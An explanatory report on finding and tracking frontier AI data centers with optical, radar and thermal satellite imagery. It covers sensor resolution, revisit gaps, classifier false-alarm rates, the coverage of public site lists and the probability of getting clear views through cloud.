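# Monitoring Frontier AI Data Centers by Satellite Through Revisit Gaps and Cloud Cover

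## What satellites can observe at an AI data center

Satellite monitoring of AI data centers means using images from orbit to find these sites, follow their construction and estimate how much computing they can support. An AI data center is one or more buildings that house the computers on which companies train and run AI systems. A *frontier AI data center* has enough AI chips to train or run the most capable models. It usually draws at least 100 megawatts of electricity today. The largest reach a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), enough for around a million American homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

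Owners announce some of what they build and local authorities publish some of the permits, but these records can be late, incomplete or too optimistic. Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on what the owner reports. They cannot show the chips inside the building or the work the chips do, so an analyst has to draw conclusions from the equipment outdoors.

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, runs the most detailed public effort to monitor AI data centers by satellite. Its hub opened in November 2025 with 13 sites in the United States. By July 2026, Epoch AI counted 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank with a longer record of reading images of nuclear facilities, used the same skills to study two sites in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center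 Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Its author had also annotated images for Epoch AI, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, sells companies a data center model that draws partly on satellite images.

Investors and AI companies monitor data centers to follow competitors, governments to plan for electricity demand, and residents to check permits. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered airplane showed 35 gas turbines at a site in Memphis where the AI company xAI had permits for 15. Some researchers also propose using satellite images to help verify international agreements on AI.

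### The parts of a site, and why so many stand outdoors

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and AI chips are packed very close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet of 72 chips that is a little over 2 meters tall, takes up about half a square meter of floor and uses more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses 10 kilowatts. At 100 kilowatts each, 1,000 racks would use 100 megawatts and take up about 500 square meters, roughly the area of two tennis courts, not counting the aisles.

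Fans in the walls cannot carry that much heat out of so small a space. Instead a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to water, and the water carries it out of the computer rooms. From there most sites use one of two methods:

- A water-cooled chiller, which works like a refrigerator and usually stands indoors, moves the heat into a second loop of water. That loop runs to an outdoor *cooling tower*, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. From above, cooling towers are rectangular blocks with a few large round fans.
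- An *air-cooled chiller* does the refrigerating outdoors and blows air over its own coils. From above it is a long box with many small fans, usually one of a row of identical boxes on the roof or beside the hall.

The *data halls*, which hold the racks, are the largest buildings on the site and commonly have flat, pale roofs. Offices are much smaller and tend to sit near the entrance or the parking lot.

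Power equipment takes up much of the remaining ground. A *substation* takes electricity from the grid and changes its voltage for the site. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab with steel frames, boxes and cables on it. In China, and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, a building may cover it. *Backup generators*, usually diesel, take over when the main supply fails. They are narrow boxes without fans, in evenly spaced rows along the halls. The plans for one of the data centers that Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 of them. Some sites also make their own electricity with *gas turbines*, which are larger than the backup generators and have exhaust stacks that look like circles from overhead. Many sites have no turbines because the power plant is somewhere else.

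Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, shows nearly all the features that identify a data center from above. In an image from October 19, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists identified the main hall, three substations, 12 gas turbines, rows of backup generators, and both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Few sites are this easy to identify. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans visible from above, yet Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it could hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processor. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as racks draw more power, but for now it leaves a gap in satellite monitoring of one of the largest builders. Elsewhere, the combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation distinguishes a data center from a warehouse.

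### Three kinds of sensor

*Optical imagery* records reflected sunlight at visible and near-infrared wavelengths. Most published work on data centers relies on it because it looks like a photograph. Satellites cannot collect it through cloud or in darkness.

*Radar imagery*, or SAR (synthetic aperture radar), is made using microwave pulses sent by the satellite itself. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites transmit at 5.405 gigahertz (Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026, *Sentinel-1 Mission Status*). The wavelength, about 5.5 centimeters, is long enough to pass through cloud, and radar also works at night. Surfaces that send more of the pulse back to the satellite appear brighter. Steel frames and the corners between walls and ground tend to appear bright, while smooth pavement reflects the pulse away and appears dark. A series of radar images can therefore show a building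 going up during an overcast month, though a newcomer will find any single image hard to read. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar at data centers as a subject for future research, so the case for using it there rests more on physics and on results from other kinds of site than on published examples.

*Thermal imagery* records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit. It works by day and by night, but cloud blocks it. It is useful because heat can indicate whether equipment is running. Until recently the pixels were too large, with those from the thermal sensors on the American Landsat satellites measuring about 100 meters wide. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, offers pixels down to 3.5 meters. SatVu's chief executive told reporters that Landsat can show a building, while his company's imagery can show a vehicle, according to The National's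 *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026). The same article calls SatVu's cameras 30 times more powerful, which is about right if that refers to pixel width (100 divided by 3.5 is 29). The headline is misleading, because a thermal camera records the temperature of roofs, walls and outdoor machines, and an analyst infers from those what is happening inside.

### Resolution: one fan at four pixel sizes

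*Resolution* is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For comparison, the cooling fans that Epoch AI identified at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, are each 5.5 meters across, with an area of about 24 square meters. Epoch AI identified seven cooling towers there, with two fans each.

With 10-meter pixels, each covering 100 square meters, the fan fills at most a quarter of one pixel. It darkens that pixel slightly and can't be distinguished from a patch of tar. The hall is visible at this resolution, as is bare soil where there used to be a field. With 3-meter pixels, the fan is not quite two pixels across. A row of towers may appear as a dark strip beside the building, but neighboring fans blur together, so any count would be a guess.

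At 50 centimeters per pixel, the same fan is 11 pixels across and appears as a circle clear enough for anyone to count. At 30 centimeters it is 18 pixels across, so its diameter can be measured more accurately. Misplacing the edge by one pixel changes the measured diameter by about 5 percent, compared with 9 percent at 50 centimeters. Fan diameter is used to estimate how much heat a tower can remove.

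Smaller fans are harder to distinguish. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the air-cooled chillers have 24 fans each. If each fan is about a meter wide, it spans two pixels at 50-centimeter resolution and a little over three at 30. The Federation of American Scientists gives 50 centimeters as the minimum resolution for recognizing the main parts of a site, but warns that chiller fans generally become distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimeters. Epoch AI recommends 30 centimeters or finer for identifying cooling equipment.

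Published images and advertised resolutions can overstate the detail a satellite records. Epoch AI's close-ups of the fans in Omaha and Abilene came from Vexcel, a company that photographs from airplanes, so they show more detail than a satellite would capture over a country that does not allow such flights. Sellers also process their images. Satellogic (2026), which operates about 20 small satellites, offers 50-centimeter images from a camera whose native resolution is 70 centimeters. This processing can make edges crisper, but it does not make counts of objects near the camera's original resolution limit reliable.

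### Revisit and tasking

The *revisit interval* is the time between successive chances for a satellite system to image the same place. Each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its track every 12 days, so two evenly spaced satellites pass every 6 days. Sentinel-1 and its optical counterpart, Sentinel-2, follow a fixed plan, and the public can download whatever they collect.

Commercial operators mostly work by *tasking*, in which a customer orders a new image of a chosen place and the satellite turns to point at it. Turning gives the satellite more chances each week to photograph a site, but the views are slanted, so a tall hall can hide the equipment behind it. Customers can also buy older images from an archive, which is usually easier than getting a new one.

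| System | Sensor | Resolution | Nominal revisit | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | Optical | 10 m | 5 days with two satellites | Free |
| Sentinel-1 | Radar | About 5 by 20 m | 6 days with two satellites | Free |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Optical and thermal | 30 m; thermal 100 m | 8 days with both | Free |
| Planet (PlanetScope) | Optical | About 3 m | About daily | Paid |
| Satellogic | Optical | 50 cm processed, 70 cm native | Better than daily | Paid |
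| Vantor | Optical | About 30 cm | Daily or better | Paid |
| Airbus (Pléiades Neo) | Optical | About 30 cm | About daily | Paid |
| ICEYE | Radar | About 25 cm in its finest modes | Daily or better | Paid |
| HotSat-2 | Thermal | 3.5 m | Limited: one satellite | Paid |

The commercial figures are rounded and reflect what operators advertise, so they describe favorable conditions. A revisit does not guarantee a usable image. For optical and thermal systems, clouds lengthen the gap between usable images, sometimes greatly.

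Commercial optical images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest rate, an image of the Abilene site, which covers about 3.5 square kilometers, would cost about $50. Actual prices are higher, in part because sellers usually set a minimum area, and the same source puts a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At the upper end, weekly images of one site could cost more than $100,000 a year. Analysts therefore rely on free images for routine checks and buy high-resolution ones at chosen moments.

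The free systems changed during 2026. ESA's *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates* (2026) scheduled the end of Sentinel-1A's operations for June 29, leaving the newer Sentinel-1C and 1D as the working pair. The older Sentinel-2A is flying alongside the two regular Sentinel-2 satellites until December 31, 2026, according to ESA's *Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem*. In March, Albani (2026), reporting for the agency, described an extension to the end of 2027 as under consideration. Anyone planning a series of Sentinel-2 images for 2027 would do better to count on only two satellites.

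Epoch AI's documentation, updated in December 2026, lists Vantor and Airbus as paid suppliers of both archive images and newly ordered ones. Radar capacity is also growing, and SpaceX launched four more radar satellites on December 4 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches 4 Earth-observing radar satellites, and 1 mystery spacecraft, to orbit*). The thermal imager HotSat-2 has moved from first images to routine orders and deliveries, according to SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite*. It is still a single satellite, and SatVu (2026) associates rapid revisits with a planned fleet of eight.

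### Five questions, in order

An analyst who looks at a possible site has five things to settle, and each answer leans on the ones before it.

1. **Is there a site?** Large halls with the right equipment around them, or cleared land where a company has said it will build.
2. **What stage is it at?** Soil, foundations, steel, roofs and outdoor machinery appear in a fairly regular order.
3. **How much power can it use?** The number and size of the cooling units set a rough figure, and substations and permits help to check it.
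4. **Is it running?** Heat is the most direct sign from orbit. Parked cars show little more than that staff are present.
5. **What is it for?** This covers who uses the chips, and whether they train models, serve customers or do something unrelated to AI.

Analysts can be most confident about whether a data center exists and least confident about who uses it. A hall the size of several football fields is hard to miss once an analyst knows which county to search, although the Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone can reliably pick out data centers with no prior lead. Construction stages are directly visible, but power capacity has to be inferred. Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that about 80 percent of its estimates of computing power demand fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Operation is even harder to judge, because capacity is only an upper limit, and average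 consumption at these sites is typically 60 to 80 percent of it. Images offer very little evidence of who uses a data center. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building can leave its user unknown, since the contracts under which AI companies rent computing are often secret.

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see the chips, but defends satellite monitoring for tracking construction progress and making broad estimates of capacity. The two positions are closer than they first appear, because the federation mostly defends the method for different questions from the ones Heim and Pilz raised.

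The one exception to this ordering is that a negative answer to the fourth question can be far firmer than a positive one. If a clear, recent image shows a hall without a roof, no one is running a cluster of AI chips in it, whatever the owner has announced.

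## Finding candidate sites

Most searches for an AI data center begin with text. A newspaper names a county, a company describes a project to investors, or a local authority publishes a permit, and an analyst then looks for the buildings in satellite images of the area. The main public inventories rely on such leads. The alternative is to search a wide area by image alone, usually with software that flags places resembling known data centers. This is much harder, and it matters most to people looking for sites that nobody has announced, for instance to verify an international agreement.

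### Following a lead

Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, other organizations' databases, social media posts and its own earlier list of GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips that work together). OpenAI's site in Abilene was already on that list. The firm Aterio reported the Goodnight data center, a project of the developer Crusoe, and Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*.

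The Mississippi case shows how rough a lead can be. Epoch AI's researchers had read only that some of the Amazon sites were in Madison County. They went on in three steps:

1. They opened Google Earth, a free viewer for satellite and aerial images, on a large part of the county and looked for freshly cleared land. A patch of bare soil big enough for several halls stands out from fields and forest even at that scale.
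2. They zoomed in on the cleared land and found buildings that could be data centers.
3. They compared these buildings with an Amazon data center that they had already identified in Indiana. The designs matched, and they recorded a new Amazon site.

The match was convincing because Amazon repeats a standard design and a news report had already identified the owner and county. Without that report, the match would have been weaker, since the analyst would have had to rule out every other company that builds long, pale halls.

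When Epoch AI's researchers can't find a site by looking through images, they use AI tools to search for documents, which often contain a more exact address. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new customers can also help. Local governments differ in what they publish, and countries differ even more, so a search that depends on leads will find more sites where public records are good, whether or not more sites exist there.

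Many new data centers cluster near major power infrastructure and fiber networks, so the area around a known site is worth checking for others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) worked in the same order on a larger scale in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. They used private data providers and other sources to compile a list of 403 American *hyperscale* data centers, very large facilities that serve the big cloud and internet companies, and then checked the list against satellite images. A facility qualified if it had a suitable operator, a capacity in the tens of megawatts and a footprint typical of such buildings. Images show the footprint, but the operator's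 name usually has to come from a document.

Guidi and colleagues estimate that these facilities used 68 to 99 terawatt-hours of electricity in the year to April 2025, depending on how heavily they are assumed to run. Using International Energy Agency figures, they derive a total of about 120 terawatt-hours for all American hyperscale data centers, so the facilities on their list would account for roughly 56 to 82 percent of the total. Allowing for uncertainty in that total would widen the range.

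However, a list of hyperscale data centers is a poor guide to frontier AI sites. The median facility on this list has a capacity of 36 megawatts. Virginia has the most facilities, with 142, followed by Oregon with 56 and Ohio with 38. On Epoch AI's list of AI data centers, Texas comes first with 14, Ohio and Virginia have 7 each, and Oregon is not among the top five states. The totals are not comparable because Epoch AI often counts a whole campus as one data center, but the difference in ranking suggests that searching only the established data center regions would miss much of the new construction.

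### Telling a data center from a warehouse or factory

An AI data center needs cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, all on a large scale. Other buildings have one or two of these, so only the combination identifies a data center. A factory may need heavy cooling and its own substation, but many factories can stop work when the power fails, so they have less need for rows of generators. A hospital has chillers and a few generators but rarely needs a large substation. An ordinary warehouse needs little of any of this equipment.

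The fans on a cooling unit may appear only as dark holes in the top of a rectangular box. Exhaust stacks sometimes help identify generators. A substation is worth looking for even at a site that makes its own electricity, because such sites almost always connect to the grid eventually.

Each feature can be missing from the images of a real data center:

- **Cooling.** At Amazon's standard halls, which lack obvious fans, the generators and the substation may still be visible, and an analyst can compare the hall with a known Amazon building, as in Madison County.
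- **Substation.** Where a building covers the substation, as it may in China or the Gulf, cables still come out of it, though an analyst needs a sharp image to see them.
- **All three.** Builders install the outdoor equipment late. Before then, cleared land and an empty shell could just as well become a warehouse, and only a document or a later image will settle the matter.

A site that uses a lot of power and needs a lot of cooling isn't necessarily an AI data center, since the same is true of cryptocurrency mines, for example.

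*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, uses American building statistics to show how unusual cooling equipment is. Of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters, 43 percent have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of those that size or smaller. A data center that uses 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would fit into roughly 2,000 square meters but would need an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which would look odd on such a small building.

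The argument works less well for the largest sites. A frontier data hall can easily exceed 18,500 square meters, and at that size nearly half of all commercial buildings have a cooling tower anyway. What stands out there is the number of units. Smaller facilities have the opposite problem, because their cooling equipment becomes ordinary:

| Power used by the facility | Typical outdoor cooling | Where else it occurs |
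|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Array of cooling towers, or a large chiller plant | Rare on a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 0.1 MW | A few small air-conditioning units | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

A whole 0.1-megawatt facility fits into a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing about its exterior would reveal what it is.

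### Searching by image alone

A common way to search by image is to have software convert each patch of ground into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, that summarizes what the patch looks like. Earth Genome's *Visualizing a Planet of Embeddings* describes a worldwide index of this kind, made from Sentinel-2 images, with 384 numbers for each place. To compare two places, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results:

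similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

If the embeddings have the same geometric length, a higher sum means that the two places have more similar embeddings.

Google's *Similarity Search with Satellite Embedding Dataset* describes a procedure for finding places that resemble known examples. The user picks reference places, which here would be known data centers, and calculates how similar every other place in the region is to them. The user then keeps the places that score above a threshold, checks them by eye, and adjusts the references and the threshold if the results are poor. Lowering the threshold finds more of the real sites but also more false matches.

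Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show cooling fans, so the software has to rely on roofs, bare ground and site layout, all of which look similar at warehouses. This search can shorten the list of sites where an analyst needs sharper images, but it can't confirm that any of them is a data center.

Researchers can also train a *classifier*, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort images into categories. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) did this for solar farms and wind turbines worldwide, using known locations from OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers. It needed a separate model to filter out false hits, and it checked its results against international statistics on each country's total capacity. A classifier for AI data centers would have far fewer examples to learn from.

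The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier for data centers in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

The claim that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts comes from this result, but the result supports only a weaker claim. The classifier missed every facility below 10 megawatts, and the largest one it missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the sample can't have contained any between 3.2 and 10. The real limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how many large facilities Clymer tested. If there were 20, a classifier that misses 14 percent of such sites would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect score. If there were 100, a classifier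 that misses 3 percent would have about the same chance.

They also don't give a false alarm rate. A perfect detection rate means little without one, because a program that flagged every building on Earth would find every data center too.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at that size, but not how small a detectable facility can be, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. Their point about cooling separately lends the figure some support, since equipment of the size they describe makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A frontier data center of 100 megawatts is far above the limit, so the exact figure matters more for an agreement that also covers small clusters.

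### Why most hits in a wide search are false

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of the 1,000,000 large buildings in the search area are AI data centers. The *base rate*, the share of places searched that are actual targets, is then 0.1 percent. Suppose also that the classifier detects 95 percent of the data centers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings.

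It finds 950 of the 1,000 data centers. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,000 buildings, which is 9,990. Only 950 of the 10,940 hits are real, or about 9 percent. In general,

share of hits that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The number of targets in the example is realistic: Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, although this is probably an undercount.

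If a second test is as accurate as the classifier and its errors are independent of the classifier's, running it on all 10,940 hits would keep 95 percent of the real data centers and 1 percent of the false hits. That would leave about 900 real data centers and 100 false hits, so 90 percent of the remaining hits would be real. But the search would now miss nearly 100 data centers, up from 50 with the classifier alone.

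| Method | Real hits | False hits | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| With an independent second test | About 900 | About 100 | 90% |
| With a second test that repeats 30% of the false alarms | About 900 | About 3,000 | 23% |

The last row is closer to what usually happens, because two tests that both examine roofs and cooling units from above tend to fail on the same buildings. A classifier can mistake a refrigerated warehouse with rows of fans for a data center, and a person checking the classifier's hits can make the same mistake for much the same reason. Two programs trained on the same examples are also likely to share their mistakes, so running both adds less than it seems to.

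*Scalable Methods for Brick Kiln Detection and Compliance Monitoring from Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes a model for finding brick kilns in India. The model labeled 33 of 4,738 power plants as kilns, probably because both have chimneys. After its developers trained it further on other images of power plants, it made that mistake only once. This fix depended on the developers noticing which buildings the model mistook for kilns and having thousands of images of them. A team looking for data centers would need to do the same for cold stores, factories and every other type of building that resembles a data center.

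A model that detects industrial plants accurately in test images can do much worse when it searches a whole region. In one published study, researchers trained a model to find coal and steel plants, using Sentinel-2 images of known plants and an equal number of places without heavy industry. On test images held back from training, it detected about 95 percent of the coal plants, and about 96 percent of its coal plant labels were correct. The researchers then applied it to a region of northeastern India about 440 kilometers long and 415 wide, where it found only 24 of the 51 coal plants they knew of. It may have missed some because they were off-center, cut in half by the edge of an image or under cloud. About 3 percent of its 890 hits were known plants.

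The false alarm rate was nevertheless low. Each image covered about 1.2 by 1.2 kilometers, so covering the region without overlap would take nearly 130,000 images. At most 866 false hits among 130,000 images is a rate of about 0.7 percent, slightly lower than in the illustration above. Almost all the hits were wrong because so few images contained a coal plant.

The researchers next ran a second model on sharper images of the 890 places, with pixels 1.2 meters wide. It cut the list to 55 and kept 23 of the 24 known plants. Five of the other places turned out to be coal plants missing from the researchers' data, so about half of the 55 were real plants. The second model had done worse than the first in laboratory tests, but it was still useful because the sharper images showed details that the first model's images did not. It could not recover the 27 known plants that the first model had missed,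 so the search as a whole found fewer than half of the known plants.

The researchers suggest using images from two or three dates, which should remove false hits caused by small clouds. Evidence from outside the images is even better for identifying a data center. Permits and company announcements have errors of their own, but a refrigerated warehouse won't have a permit for a data center. Electricity records could also help, because data centers use power at a steady rate day and night and most commercial buildings don't. Koopmanschap and Barten treat electricity records and images as independent, so a building that looks ordinary may still stand out by its consumption. However, getting the records requires the utility's cooperation, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power at a steady rate, so even the errors in these records are not fully independent of those in the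 images.

Leads are useful because they raise the base rate. A credible report that a company is building in a certain county can narrow the search to that county. If 1 large building in 100 there is a data center, 49 percent of the hits from the same classifier are real, up from 9 percent in the earlier example. The narrower search also leaves a few dozen hits, which one analyst can inspect by eye, instead of more than 10,000, which would take a team.

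### How much of the world's AI computing the public lists cover

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported Epoch AI's November 2025 estimate that its list covered 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Even the low end of that interval is double the 2025 estimate.

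Epoch AI compares the computing power at the sites on its list with a worldwide total it derives from chip sales, which lets it estimate how much is missing without knowing where the missing sites are. The list misses between 21 and 70 percent of the total, so it is unclear whether the list covers most of the world's AI computing power.

Many of the chips missing from Epoch AI's data are probably in older buildings, or in sites below 100 megawatts that Epoch AI has had no reason to study, rather than in hidden sites. Epoch AI mostly lists data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, gives priority to the largest and has so far concentrated on the United States. It acknowledges, however, that some sites will be so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them.

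Chip sales can help narrow down what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, about 78 percent, to the companies that own them. At that point, its list of sites accounted for only 15 percent of the chips, so most had a known owner but no known location. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

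That bound is very loose. The largest known site by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If the untraced chips are about as powerful as an H100, the sales figures alone can't rule out a hidden site nearly as big as Colossus 2. The better reasons to doubt that such a site exists are that it would need a vast amount of land, cooling and electricity, and would have to hold all the untraced chips.

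Because the list has gaps, it is better evidence for the sites it includes than for the absence of others. A country with no entries may still have large data centers, and a company's share of the listed sites may differ a good deal from its share of the world's computing.

### What it means to find nothing

Finding no data center in a region is evidence that none is there, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to detect one. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the region contains an unannounced site. If the search would detect such a site 95 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1 percent. The chance falls only to about 15 percent if the search would detect the site 30 percent of the time.

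Deliberate concealment is the main reason to fear that the detection rate is low. Published results come mostly from data centers whose owners had no particular reason to hide them and often advertised them. An owner who wants to avoid detection will try to remove the signs that analysts rely on, and no public test has measured how well that works. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they say hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out and describe the subject as under-investigated. Whistleblowers and records of chip sales can reveal sites that images miss, because neither depends on how a building looks.

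A failed search is much stronger evidence against a specific claim than a general one. If a company says that a large data center is operating at a certain address, and a clear, recent image shows an empty field, the claim is false or the address is wrong. For a wider search, an analyst should report the area covered, the dates and resolution of the images, and the smallest site that the search could have detected. Without these details, readers can't tell whether "no data centers found" means that someone checked every large building in sharp images from last week or skimmed two-year-old images of a province half covered by cloud.

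## Planning images around revisit gaps and cloud

Once an analyst knows where a site is, they need to get images of it in time. Sentinel-2 passes every five days, but cloud sometimes covers the site and makes the image useless. The wait for a usable image depends on how often satellites pass, how cloudy the place is and how long its cloudy spells last. The analyst can use simple arithmetic to estimate the wait from these factors well enough for planning.

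### The chance of at least one clear view

Let p be the chance that the site is clear on any one pass, and n the number of passes in the period. If the weather on each pass is independent of the weather on the others, the chance that all of them are cloudy is (1 − p)ⁿ. So

chance of at least one clear view = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A satellite that revisits a site every 5 days makes 6 passes in 30 days. If each pass has a 33 percent chance of a clear view, the chance of at least one clear view is 1 − 0.67⁶, or 91 percent. If each pass has only a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one clear view falls to 1 − 0.90⁶, or 47 percent.

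The same formula gives the wait needed for a chosen chance of a clear view. For a 95 percent chance, an analyst needs 8 passes (40 days) at p = 0.33 and 29 passes (nearly five months) at p = 0.10.

The value 0.33 comes from the average cloudiness of the whole planet. In *Spatial and Temporal Distribution of Clouds Observed by MODIS*, King, Platnick and colleagues (2013) used up to 12 years of data from an instrument on two NASA satellites and found that cloud covers about 67 percent of the Earth at any time. Data centers are built on land, which is less cloudy (about 55 percent) than the oceans (about 72 percent), and the land figure suggests a p of 0.45. But cloud fraction is an average over many small patches of ground, while an analyst usually wants a whole site clear at once. NASA puts the share of completely cloud-free skies over land at 30 percent. For a site a kilometer or two across,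 the right value probably lies between 0.30 and 0.45, so 0.33 is a slightly cautious starting point where no local figure exists.

Satellite archives give a higher average. Li and Chen (2020), in *Global Revisit Interval Analysis of Landsat-8 -9 and Sentinel-2A -2B Data*, counted an average of 141 daytime observations per point on land in 2018 from Landsat 8 and both Sentinel-2 satellites. After they weighted each observation by the cloud cover of its scene, 82 remained, so p was about 0.58. Time of day may explain part of the difference, since these satellites pass in mid-morning and cloud over land is somewhat heavier in the afternoon.

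Global averages are of little use in very clear or very cloudy places. Li and Chen checked three locations pixel by pixel for Landsat 8 alone. A point in the Algerian Sahara had 43 clear views out of 46 in the year. A point in southern Sweden had 16, and one in the Brazilian Amazon had 9, or about one every 40 days. Their weighting method had predicted nearly 19 for Sweden and nearly 10 for the Amazon, so it somewhat overestimated the number of clear views in both cloudier places.

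### When cloud persists

The formula treats each pass as a fresh draw, but a weather front or a rainy season can keep a site under cloud for several passes in a row. Suppose that p is still 0.33 in the long run, but that after a cloudy pass the next one is also cloudy 80 percent of the time. For all six passes to be cloudy, the first must be (a chance of 0.67) and the next five must each repeat it:

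0.67 × 0.8⁵ = 0.22

The chance of at least one clear view in 30 days therefore falls from 91 to 78 percent, and a 95 percent chance takes 13 passes (65 days) instead of 8. The 80 percent is an assumption for illustration. An analyst can estimate the real figure from a year or more of past images by calculating the share of cloudy passes that were followed by another cloudy pass.

Planning with a yearly average causes a similar error when p varies by season. If p at a site is 0.60 in the dry half of the year and 0.06 in the wet half, the average is 0.33, and the formula gives a 91 percent chance of a clear view in 30 days. The actual chance is over 99 percent in the dry season but only 31 percent in the wet season, so a plan for the wet season should use the wet-season figure.

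### How long the gaps are

The *clear-view interval* is the time between two usable images of the same place. Over a long period T, a satellite system with revisit interval r makes T/r passes, of which a share p is clear. Dividing T by the number of clear passes gives

mean clear-view interval = r / p

For a 5-day revisit and a p of one third, that is 15 days.

An analyst can date a change only to within a *date bracket*, the span between the last image without the change and the first image with it. Date brackets are longer on average than the gaps between images, because a change at a random time is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one. Suppose a site has two gaps, one of 5 days and one of 25, for an average of 15 days. The long gap covers 25 of the 30 days, so the change has a five-in-six chance of falling in it, and the average bracket is nearly 22 days.

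The general formula follows from looking forward and backward from the event. A random event falls, on average, halfway between two passes, so the next pass comes r/2 later. If that pass is cloudy, the analyst has to wait for another, and the average wait from the event to the first clear image works out at r/p − r/2. The last clear image before the event is just as far back on average. Adding the two gives

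mean date bracket = 2r/p − r = r(2 − p) / p

With the same numbers, the first image to show the change arrives an average of 12.5 days after the event, and the bracket is 25 days long.

Persistent cloud bunches the clear passes together and leaves long gaps between the bunches, which lengthens the date brackets. In the example with 80 percent persistence, the average bracket grows from 25 days to about 38, even though the mean clear-view interval stays the same because the share of clear passes has not changed.

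| Chance of a clear pass, 5-day revisit | Clear view within 30 days | Mean clear-view interval | Mean date bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 99% | 9 days | 13 days |
| 0.33 | 91% | 15 days | 25 days |
| 0.33, with persistent cloud | 78% | 15 days | 38 days |
| 0.10 | 47% | 50 days | 95 days |

### What the records show by region

In *Assessing global Sentinel-2 coverage dynamics and data availability for operational Earth observation*, Sudmanns, Tiede and colleagues (2019) analyzed the records of about 1.36 million Sentinel-2 scenes from 2017. Each scene is a tile roughly 100 kilometers on a side, and they called it clear if cloud covered less than 10 percent of it. Their results are for broad regions, so they give only a first idea of conditions where companies are building data centers.

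| Data center region | Average time between clear scenes in the wider region, 2017 |
|---|---|
| The Gulf | Under two weeks in the Near East |
| Texas | Mostly two to six weeks in North America, with less cloud in the west of the United States |
| Southern China | Mostly two to six weeks in Asia, with less cloud in some parts of eastern China |
| Johor, Malaysia | In parts of tropical Indonesia, at most one clear scene all year |

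These intervals are probably longer than an analyst needs to plan for today. Nearly 98 percent of the scenes came from one satellite, Sentinel-2A, because its partner had only just reached orbit. The 10 percent limit also applied to a whole tile, and an analyst watching a single site can often use a cloudier tile.

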